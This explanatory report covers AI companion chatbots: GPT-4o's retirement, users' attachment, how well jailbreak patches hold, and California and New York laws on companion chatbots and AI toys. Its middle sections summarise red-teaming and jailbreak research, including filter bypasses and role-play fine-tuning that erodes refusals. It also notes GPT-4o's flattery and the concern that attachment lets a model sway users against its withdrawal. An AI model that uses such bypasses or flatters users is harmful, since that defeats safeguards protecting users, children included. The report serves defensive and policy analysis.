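### GPT-4o leaves twice

Some users treated ChatGPT as a companion, though OpenAI had not designed it as one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and asked to have the earlier model back.

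People protested for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of emotional attachment in 27%. Other users complained that GPT-5 was less creative, or that OpenAI had taken away a tool they relied on for work. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. According to The Decoder, demands for rights and fair treatment were more common in posts that described the change as forced, but expressions of grief were not. Letting users choose their model might reduce the anger more than the grief, though the sample was small.

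On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. It said it had brought GPT-4o back in August because some subscribers needed more time to switch and preferred its warmth. It had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

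The 0.1% figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity. If it is a share of all users, the total includes people on the free version, who couldn't choose the model. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 for every 100 million daily users.

Within two weeks, some users tried to recreate GPT-4o for themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI still offered the model to developers, but using it that way takes more technical skill than opening ChatGPT. Users who moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again, because OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

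It is unclear whether the retirement was a safety repair, because OpenAI's announcement gave no safety reason for it. GPT-4o did have a known tendency to flatter people, and an update in April 2025 made this so much worse that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later began switching some emotional conversations to other models partway through, which was plainly meant as a safeguard and annoyed users who wanted to stay with GPT-4o. The case is better evidence of how changing a model affects a character than of what safety requires.

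### Why the same prompt gives a different character

A user can copy a companion's name, description and stored memories to a new model and still find that it seems like someone else. The model generates each reply from a probability distribution:

reply ~ P(reply | system prompt, memories, conversation; θ)

Here θ stands for the numbers the model learned in training. If the company changes the model, θ changes, and so do the probabilities of its possible replies, even if the prompt stays the same.

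Suppose the prompt says a character is affectionate and likes to tease, and the user writes that a job interview went badly. One model might joke about the interviewer, while another might offer sympathy and three tips for next time. Both replies could pass as affectionate, but a user who has had a year of jokes will notice the difference.

A longer prompt could describe the old model's manner more exactly, but nobody can write down every habit that users recognise. The new model would also respond to the description differently than the old one would, just as the models in the RoleFUZZER tests failed in opposite directions with the same instructions.

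Character.AI had this problem when it introduced a new model called PipSqueak 2. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users said characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. The users' written personas presumably hadn't changed. These complaints came from a feedback thread, not a blind comparison of old and new replies.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that people recognise a particular AI by its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour and its shared history with them, and that they don't give every detail equal weight. If so, a companion could forget many facts and still seem familiar, but seem like a stranger to a user if it no longer comforted them in the same way. Ru's theory is about robots and nobody has tested it as a whole, but it fits what Replika's users described.

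Users can feel a loss even when an update improves their companion. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those told that their companion now understood language better scored 21 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 14 for those told that nothing had changed. The score rose to 40 when the improved companion could also talk to thousands of people at once and love hundreds of them.

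### Whom a fast repair protects

Luka had a strong reason to act quickly, because children could get sexual replies. The company had never checked users' ages, so it couldn't remove the feature for children alone. Building a reliable age check would have taken time, and more children could have used the app in the meantime. Limiting the repair to Italy would have left children elsewhere exposed.

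The adults who lost their companions also had a reasonable complaint. They had paid Luka for the feature, and many depended on a companion that Luka advertised as good for their mood. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts the chance that a company will withdraw the product as a harmful trait of the companions themselves. On that view, Luka was responsible for some of the distress because it had encouraged the attachment before it changed anything.

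GPT-4o's flattery may have been both its fault and the reason users became attached to it. A model that agrees with people and praises them is pleasant to talk to, but it may also be dangerous for someone who is isolated or deluded. The users who would object most to a less flattering model may therefore include some of those it would protect. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who treats this kind of attachment as a safety concern, because a model can influence people to oppose its withdrawal. But a company could use that argument to dismiss every complaint as a symptom of dependence, including complaints from users who show no sign of it and just want a better writing partner back.

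Companies will face this choice often. Do and colleagues compiled 30 changes that disrupted relationships with AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, and safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of them. They analysed the 19 changes that had enough Reddit data, using about 7.1 million posts and comments. Immediately after an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal feelings rose by 11.5%. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before, a 10% rise in the odds would make it about 5.5%.

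The estimate for suicidal feelings is uncertain enough that there may have been no increase. The researchers generally included a change only if it had caused visible complaints or if users had lost the companion completely. The results may therefore overstate the effect of an ordinary patch.

### Notice, gradual change and old versions

Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which warning people before ending an interaction with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication made no clear difference on the first day, but signs of depression grew faster afterward. Only ten of the 30 disruptions came with adequate notice. Notice suits a planned retirement better than an urgent repair, because the fault stays in place while users prepare.

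**Gradual change.** *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, recommends "sunset modes" that wind a companion down slowly, along with readable copies of old chats and a deliberate farewell. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, write that no platform has deliberately designed such an ending. No experiment seems to have compared a slow change with a sudden one. A slow change might hurt users less, or it might just make them watch their companion deteriorate.

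**Practical help.** Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, let users export their conversations when it turned to business customers. Do and colleagues grouped exports with refunds, access to old versions and mental health support. They found that when companies offered none of these, the odds of lonely posts rose by an extra 49%, with a plausible range of 7% to 108%. The gap then shrank by almost 4% a day, a rate that would close it in about ten days. Because the study grouped these kinds of help together, it can't show which of them works.

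De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if users could go back to the old version. When users imagined no change, the option to go back raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Because these scenarios were imagined, the effect on people who have actually lost a companion could be larger or smaller.

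Keeping an old version also keeps its faults for the users who are most attached to it. This may be acceptable if the old model is worse at mathematics, but not if it sends sexual messages to children. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies should avoid such changes, but that doesn't help once a fault is hurting someone. A company that has to change its chatbot immediately can still explain that day what it has removed and whether the removal is permanent. Replika's users reportedly didn't know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last.

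## Experiments on whether patches hold

None of the companies in the cases so far seems to have published how often an exploit still worked after it was patched, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments. Nearly all of these tested general chatbots, so their results may not carry over exactly to a talking bear or a game villain.

### Why clips keep appearing after a good patch

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that users make N attempts to get a forbidden reply, that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts don't affect one another. Then:

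- expected successes = Np
- chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose one attempt in a thousand works, and the company ships a patch that cuts p to one in ten thousand. The table compares a popular character with an obscure one.

| Attempts | Success rate p | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000, before the patch | 0.001 | 1,000 | Practically certain |
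| 1,000,000, after the patch | 0.0001 | 100 | Practically certain |
| 1,000, before the patch | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000, after the patch | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10% |

For the popular character, the patch prevents 900 forbidden replies, but about a hundred still get through, and a clip of just one is enough for a news story. To bring the chance of any success below half, the company would have to reduce p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to less than one in 1.4 million, about 1/1,400 of its value before the patch.

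Real attempts do affect one another, because people copy what works. Suppose 1% of the million attempts copy an exploit that someone has posted, and it works half the time. Those 10,000 attempts produce 5,000 forbidden replies, about five times as many as all the others together. A patch that blocks only this exploit removes more than 80% of the forbidden replies. A narrow repair like Epic's one-word hotfix for Darth Vader works best in this situation, but only until someone posts a workaround and the success rate jumps again.

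A company also can't patch an exploit it hasn't seen. People who discover a new jailbreak sometimes keep it to themselves, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. Some DAN users did this on Discord.

Filters also block harmless messages. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.5% would wrongly block 50,000 of ten million harmless messages. If it also prevented the 900 forbidden replies, it would block about 56 harmless messages for each forbidden reply. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), so heavy users of a companion app would run into the filter regularly without breaking a rule.

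### Learning to block a jailbreak from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to a test of a hotfix. They assumed users will always find some jailbreaks, and measured how well a system can learn from the first few.

They tested six known kinds of jailbreak on three language models, including GPT-4o, each with a filter that checked the user's message before the model received it. The defence was given only a few successful examples of each kind, sometimes just one. The researchers then tried new attacks of the same kinds, along with altered versions meant to imitate users adapting to a patch. They counted false alarms on harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of messages to ChatGPT.

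Because one example is little to learn from, the researchers had another language model write 1,000 imitations of each kind of jailbreak. They compared five ways of using the imitations, and retraining the filter on them worked best. With one real example of each kind, retraining cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. At those rates, for every 1,000 attacks that succeeded before the patch, about four would still succeed if users copied the exploit and about 67 if they altered it.

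Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate against the retrained filter was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with all 1,000.

In another of the five methods, a language model wrote text patterns for ordinary code to match. This resembles adding entries to a list of banned words, as Epic may have done, except that the patterns screened the user's message. After one example of each kind of attack, the patterns cut similar attacks more than 15-fold, but their performance fell much more on altered versions than the retrained filter's did.

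All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, but the researchers considered the increase acceptable. The retrained filter added very few refusals, but the researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals steady and had trained it on harmless requests from WildChat, the same collection they tested it on. They acknowledge that this probably helped. Players' threats to a game villain don't sound much like requests to ChatGPT for help, so a company would have to measure false alarms on its own players' messages.

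The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance. Real users can see which attempts fail and keep changing them. Peng and colleagues warn that people who learn how the response system works may design attacks around it.

The method depends on someone recognising the bad replies afterwards, which is difficult for a company that doesn't store conversations. It also needs an attack to learn from, and when a toy's safeguards weaken over a long, ordinary conversation, there may be no particular message for a filter to learn to block.

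Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits failures that do little harm individually, such as a model repeating a swear word, because the company has time to patch them. A rude game character is therefore close to an ideal case, but one bad chatbot reply to a suicidal teenager may do harm before the company can patch the problem.

### Filters built to stop weapons questions

Anthropic has published some of the most extensive tests of filters. It built the filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it can't wait for a first failure before responding.

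In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of both, and the researchers train two filters on them. One checks the user's message. The other rescores the model's reply after every token and stops the reply when the score passes a threshold.

Anthropic tested two versions of this system. It invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly every question in a subject. The testers had to get answers to ten weapons questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, and sent in 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model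 would give.

The prototype would have been useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service.

The testers also found an error in the software around the filters that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged a reply. In a talking character, that is enough for several spoken sentences.

The researchers later replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The filters therefore stopped far more of these attacks than the model's training did. The starting rate was low, probably because testers had disguised many questions so heavily that the answers were no longer dangerous.

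The second version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller models as filters. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks, including kinds that the researchers had kept out of its training data, from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters caused about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and they added 23.7% to the computing needed to generate replies. This version is much more practical, but its results come from automated tests rather than thousands of hours of human testing.

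### The 2026 version and its price

Further testing showed that people could get past the 2025 design by disguising requests and replies, because its output filter checked replies without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output filters with one that checks the reply together with the question. Darth Vader's filter would also have needed the question to judge his cigarette slang.

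The combined filter cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so Anthropic looked for savings. It first put a cheaper filter in front, which passed only suspicious conversations to the expensive one. Then it replaced the cheap filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already produced while generating its reply. The probe costs almost nothing, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the larger filter. For those conversations:

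final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

Paid testers attacked all four designs, this time with eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
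|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for question and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. No attack produced answers to all eight questions with even half the detail.

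The cost saving is large and credible, but the evidence that the last design is also the safest is weaker. At the 2025 design's flaw rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Anthropic changed some questions and payments between rounds, so the attempts aren't fully comparable. Skilled testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design with two filters in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

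Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their table suggests that most of this drop did not come from the new design, because the older design, adjusted to the same standard, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final rate is still very low, and in the earlier illustration it would mean 5,000 blocked messages out of ten million instead of 50,000.

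A consumer company can't expect the same numbers for swearing or romance, which these filters don't screen for. Few people have a harmless reason to ask how to purify a restricted chemical, so a filter can block such questions without bothering many users. False alarms are more common when harmless conversations are close to the forbidden subject, as nearly all conversations in a romance game are. The 2025 filters raised refusals more noticeably on ordinary chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe, used alone, flagged more harmless science questions than the separate filters did.

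A company could write its own constitution for a children's toy or a game villain and train a filter on it. Sharma and colleagues showed that the method adapts to a new list of rules, but they only tested a change from weapons in general to chemical weapons. The probe also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a toy maker that rents a model over the internet would have to ask its provider to add one.

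### What training for a role does to safety

Filters leave the character's model unchanged, but some developers train it further on examples of how the character speaks. This can make the character more convincing than a system prompt alone would, but it can also weaken the model's earlier refusal training.

*Beware of Your Po!* (2025) measured how role-play training affects safety in 95 models, each trained for a particular role. After training, their average role-playing score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but their average safety score on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 98.46 to 74.78. If the safety score is the percentage of requests handled safely, failures rose from about 1.5% to 25%, without any jailbreak attempts. The risk also varied with the character's traits, so a developer can't test one friendly character and assume the others are equally safe.

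Comparing the same models before and after training doesn't show what caused the damage. Perhaps training a model to imitate a ruthless character makes it less careful, or perhaps any narrow extra training would weaken some of its earlier habits. The differences between characters suggest that the character is at least part of the cause. The result applies more directly to companies that train a model for each character than to those that only write a system prompt.

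*Beware of Your Po!* proposes Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), which adjusts the safety part of a model's training to each role. Its developers report that it improved role-playing while maintaining safety. Even if it works as well as reported, a character could pass AdvBench, which tests plainly harmful requests, and still flirt with a child or hand out undeserved rewards.

Safety and role-playing also conflict in a way that better training may not remove, because a threat that is appropriate from a villain would be a serious failure from a shop assistant. *Too Good to be Bad* found that safety training that discourages threats in general makes the villain less convincing. Role training that encourages threats may weaken refusals the developer still wants. A developer could leave the character fairly free and put firm limits in a separate filter, but the filter would have to know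 which character is speaking to avoid blocking the villain's threats.

### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by having experts try to break them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the time needed varied widely. AISI compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a newly invented method for the later system. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

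Progress was slower on most other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability, measured by its score on difficult science questions, and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It concluded that safeguards improve mainly when companies put effort into them. Switching to a more capable model therefore won't necessarily make a toy safer.

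Tests in 2026 showed that determined experts could still jailbreak new models. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. Researchers who specialise in attacks keep finding new ones, and in February AISI announced an automated technique that defeats the best-defended systems.

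For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. It also says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the gap and tests the fix. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to launch, according to the security vendor Penligent, which summarised OpenAI's documentation. Some took only hours, though the testers had extensive access that ordinary users don't.

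A cheaper test of the same model gave the opposite result. The research group FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the group found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 after spending more than $14,200 searching on each. Finding one cost about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 on Grok 4.5.

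The two GPT-5.6 results are compatible because FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones. As in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, a company can, with effort, block most copies of known attacks and many variations, but someone with enough skill and time may still find a new attack.

Consumer characters mostly face people who copy known attacks, so a deployer can gain a lot by choosing a well-defended provider. But FAR.AI's tests covered weapons, explosives and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also started with hacking in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A deployer that needs a bear character to avoid sexual topics, or a shop assistant to stick to groceries, will have to test that itself.

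## Laws on companion chatbots and AI toys

Skilled attackers still get through the best filters, so no company could guarantee compliance with a law against every bad reply. In California and New York, the two American states that have gone furthest, some rules require only reasonable care. New York's newest companion law, however, lists forbidden replies and makes no exception for companies that took reasonable care. Both states have also banned a whole class of toys, regardless of what the toys say. None of these laws addresses users who provoke a bad reply on purpose, so the company's liability in those cases depends on each law's wording.

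### California's first companion law

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect the following January. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot's platform available to people in California, has four main duties:

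- Tell users that the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person would be misled.
- Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, with referrals to a crisis line.
- Tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
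- Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

The rule on sexual content covers only images and direct instructions to the child, so it may not apply when a chatbot writes a sex scene with a 14-year-old user.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, technical help or a company's internal work. It also exempts a video game bot that replies only about the game, "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and cannot keep up a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game. Simple voice assistants are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to produce emotional responses in the user.

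A jailbreak could remove the exemption for game characters that "cannot" discuss sex, since a character that does so when a player types the right stage direction evidently can. But a court might read "cannot" as "is designed not to", because otherwise hardly any character run by a language model would qualify. The law firm ZwillGen sees a similar problem in the law's main definition, which depends on what a chatbot can do, not on its purpose. If users can prompt a general model into acting human over several turns, the law probably covers it.

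Customer service bots have a milder version of this problem. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge that remembers returning guests and chats warmly with them. The concierge may be meeting guests' social needs as well as booking rooms.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents had sued OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

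The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but replaces its duties towards known minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The old duties therefore seem to lapse six months before most of their replacements start.

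Operators will have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, they must assess its risks to children and document what they did to reduce them. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. Replacing the model behind a character would probably count, so it could take longer to ship than a fix like Epic's one-word hotfix for Darth Vader, which probably wouldn't count.

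Several of the default settings correspond to failures in the AI toys. A child's chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next, and it must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and over, an operator can turn memory on by default only if the operator has effective controls against the "degradation" of the chatbot's safety measures, which may include limits on long conversations. This rule addresses the fault in the GoLabs panda, whose safeguards stayed weak after a restart.

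Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot conduct towards children. These include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Megan Garcia's complaint about her son's chatbot largely concerned such behaviour.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over violations of many of the duties, but emotional harm must be serious and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Chatbots already on the market must undergo their first independent audit by January 2029.

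An operator that bars minors avoids most of these requirements, but it must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Character.AI and Meta had already chosen to bar minors before the law passed.

### New York's two companion laws

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's, according to Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025). It requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal statements, and to regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human.

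The definition in New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) is narrower than California's. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining information about earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law joins these criteria with "and", so a chatbot that lacks any one of them appears to fall outside it.

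Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists 12 unsafe features. These include sexually explicit replies and encouraging a child to keep secrets, but also ordinary parts of conversation, such as flattery, personal opinions and the use of personal details that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier.

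An operator may offer these features only after checking a user's age, and only if it does not know the user to be a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

In Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum said several of its categories were broad or undefined, which left it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended and prohibited behaviour began. The Business Council of New York State said in a memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools.

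### The two toy bans

Both states also banned some toys for a few years. The table is based on the enacted California text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) and the amended New York bill in the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Starts | 1 January 2027, the usual date, since the text gives none | 22 February 2027 |
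| Ends | 1 January 2031 | Five years after it starts |
| Toys covered | Made or marketed for play by children under 16 | Designed or intended for children 12 and younger |
| Type of chatbot | SB 243's companion chatbot | The AI companion with all three features |
| Who can sue under the ban | A person injured by a violation | The attorney general, without proof of injury |
| Amount | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day per violation |

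Short summaries of these laws can mislead. GovBuddy's summary lists possession of AI toys among the things California prohibits, but the text covers only possession with intent to sell, so it doesn't apply to parents who simply have one at home.

New York's ban applies to anyone who makes, distributes or sells a chatbot toy, and WXXI News' *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026) reports that sellers face the daily penalty. But the enforcement clause lets the attorney general act against "an operator", defined as someone who operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. The bill's first version, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), would have allowed a case against any person or firm. A shop that merely stocks the toy could now argue that the attorney general cannot act against it, though a court might decide that selling the toy counts as providing the companion.

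The law's three-feature definition of a companion toy matters more. ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* presents memory and questions about feelings as examples of what makes a toy a companion, but the law seems to require both. If so, a company could remove the memory and keep selling the toy in New York. The law might never have covered the 2025 version of Miko 3, which had poor memory.

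Neither ban covers toys that families already own, so a toy panda bought for Christmas 2026 can stay in use. The companion chatbot laws may still apply to whoever runs its chatbot.

### Which law reaches which product

The definitions give some odd results when applied to four products from the earlier cases. Darth Vader left Fortnite before any of these laws took effect, so his row is hypothetical, but the same questions apply to Epic's newer characters.

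| Product | California's companion laws | New York's 2025 companion law | New York's law on minors | Toy bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader in Fortnite | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| A chat character in Where Winds Meet | Probably | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Probably | Only with all three features | Yes | California's probably; New York's only with all three features |
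| A shop bot such as Amazon's Rufus | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if it answers unrelated questions | No |

Vader probably falls outside California's definition of a companion chatbot because he didn't sustain a relationship with players. Disney said his conversations weren't stored, and he joined a squad only temporarily. If a court disagreed, the law's exemption for video game characters would be little help, because he also talked about subjects outside the game, such as food and the Spanish language. Epic's newer characters direct players who mention self-harm to professional help. This safeguard may disqualify them from the exemption, which, read literally, covers only characters that cannot discuss self-harm.

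The characters in Where Winds Meet are closer to companions. They befriend players and later send them gifts, and one took part in sexual role-play, so the exemption probably does not apply either.

New York's law on minors has no exemption for games. The features it classifies as unsafe include any output suggesting that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive". Vader would meet that description just by introducing himself, without a jailbreak. Legislators were presumably thinking of chatbots that pose as a child's friend, and the attorney general may choose not to enforce the law against games with characters like Vader. Until she says so, a game company has to check the ages of its New York players or risk enforcement.

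The same law exempts a customer service bot only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A shop bot that writes Python code doesn't qualify. Off-topic answers that used to use up some of a shop's computing power could therefore bring its bot under a law on companion chatbots. Telling a 15-year-old customer that she has wonderful taste might then count as flattery.

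### When the user provoked the reply

Under SB 243, a successful jailbreak doesn't by itself prove a violation. The operator has to maintain a protocol on self-harm and take reasonable measures for users it knows are minors, and a user may get around both even if the operator has complied. An adult who deliberately got a chatbot to say something it is meant to refuse would also struggle to show that the company injured him.

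The standard for what is reasonable will probably become stricter as defences improve. In 2023 a company could plausibly say that nobody knew how to stop role-play jailbreaks. That claim is harder to make once researchers have shown that a filter can learn to block most copies of an attack from one example. A company that had seen a clip of an exploit and done nothing for a month would struggle to argue that it had acted reasonably.

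Adam's Law strengthens that argument by requiring tests and records. It defines a child safety risk as a reasonably foreseeable risk of certain harms, and a teenager trying to jailbreak a chatbot is easy to foresee. If a company's own assessment showed that its safeguards weakened after 30 minutes, the company would find it hard to blame a child who talked to the chatbot for 40 minutes. The penalty depends on the number of children affected, so outside testers, who are adults, can't trigger it on their own. But the law requires a channel for third parties to report incidents, and a company that received a report would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

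The wording on causation also changed. A version analysed by a California State Assembly committee covered harms "proximately caused" by a chatbot's use, but the enacted text uses only "caused". Proximate cause is a legal limit that can excuse a defendant when someone else's unexpected act was mainly responsible for the harm. Removing "proximately" may make it harder for defendants to blame the user, although courts often apply the limit even when a law doesn't mention it.

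New York's law on minors is the strictest. It has no reasonable-measures clause, and it applies to outputs "at any point" in a conversation. For opinions and emotional appeals, it covers "prompted or unprompted" replies. It doesn't use that phrase for sexual content, so a company might argue that the law treats provoked sexual replies differently. A company might also argue that a single freak reply isn't a "design feature". Neither argument looks strong if such replies happen repeatedly.

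The company has a better defence if the user fooled the age check, because the law protects only users whom the operator actually knows to be minors. A 15-year-old who gets past a proper check isn't covered, though one whose age the operator knows is still protected after tricking the character.

In the earlier illustration, a patched character still gave 100 forbidden replies in a million attempts. If ten of those went to known minors in New York and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250,000, regardless of how good the filter was. Under Adam's Law, the company might owe nothing for the same ten replies if its measures were reasonable.

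Terms of service give companies little protection. New York's law voids any contract term that shifts this liability to someone else as a condition of using the product. A clause like SpiralAI's ban on prompt injection could therefore justify closing an account, but it could not shift liability to a teenage user.

Under the toy bans, making or selling the toy is the violation, regardless of whether the toy ever said anything wrong or who prompted it to.

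Ordinary product liability law is closer to California's approach. In most American states, a manufacturer has to guard against foreseeable misuse, such as someone standing on a chair. The injured person usually has to show that a safer design was practical, and their own conduct may reduce the damages. Companies can now foresee jailbreaking, but an adult who insisted on a harmful answer would still have a weaker claim than a child. Garcia's case left unsettled how far a chatbot's words count as a product. SB 243 leaves claims under other laws intact.

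In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred chatbots for minors unless the company could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Since no company can guarantee that, the bill would have worked much like a ban.

### Bans or standards

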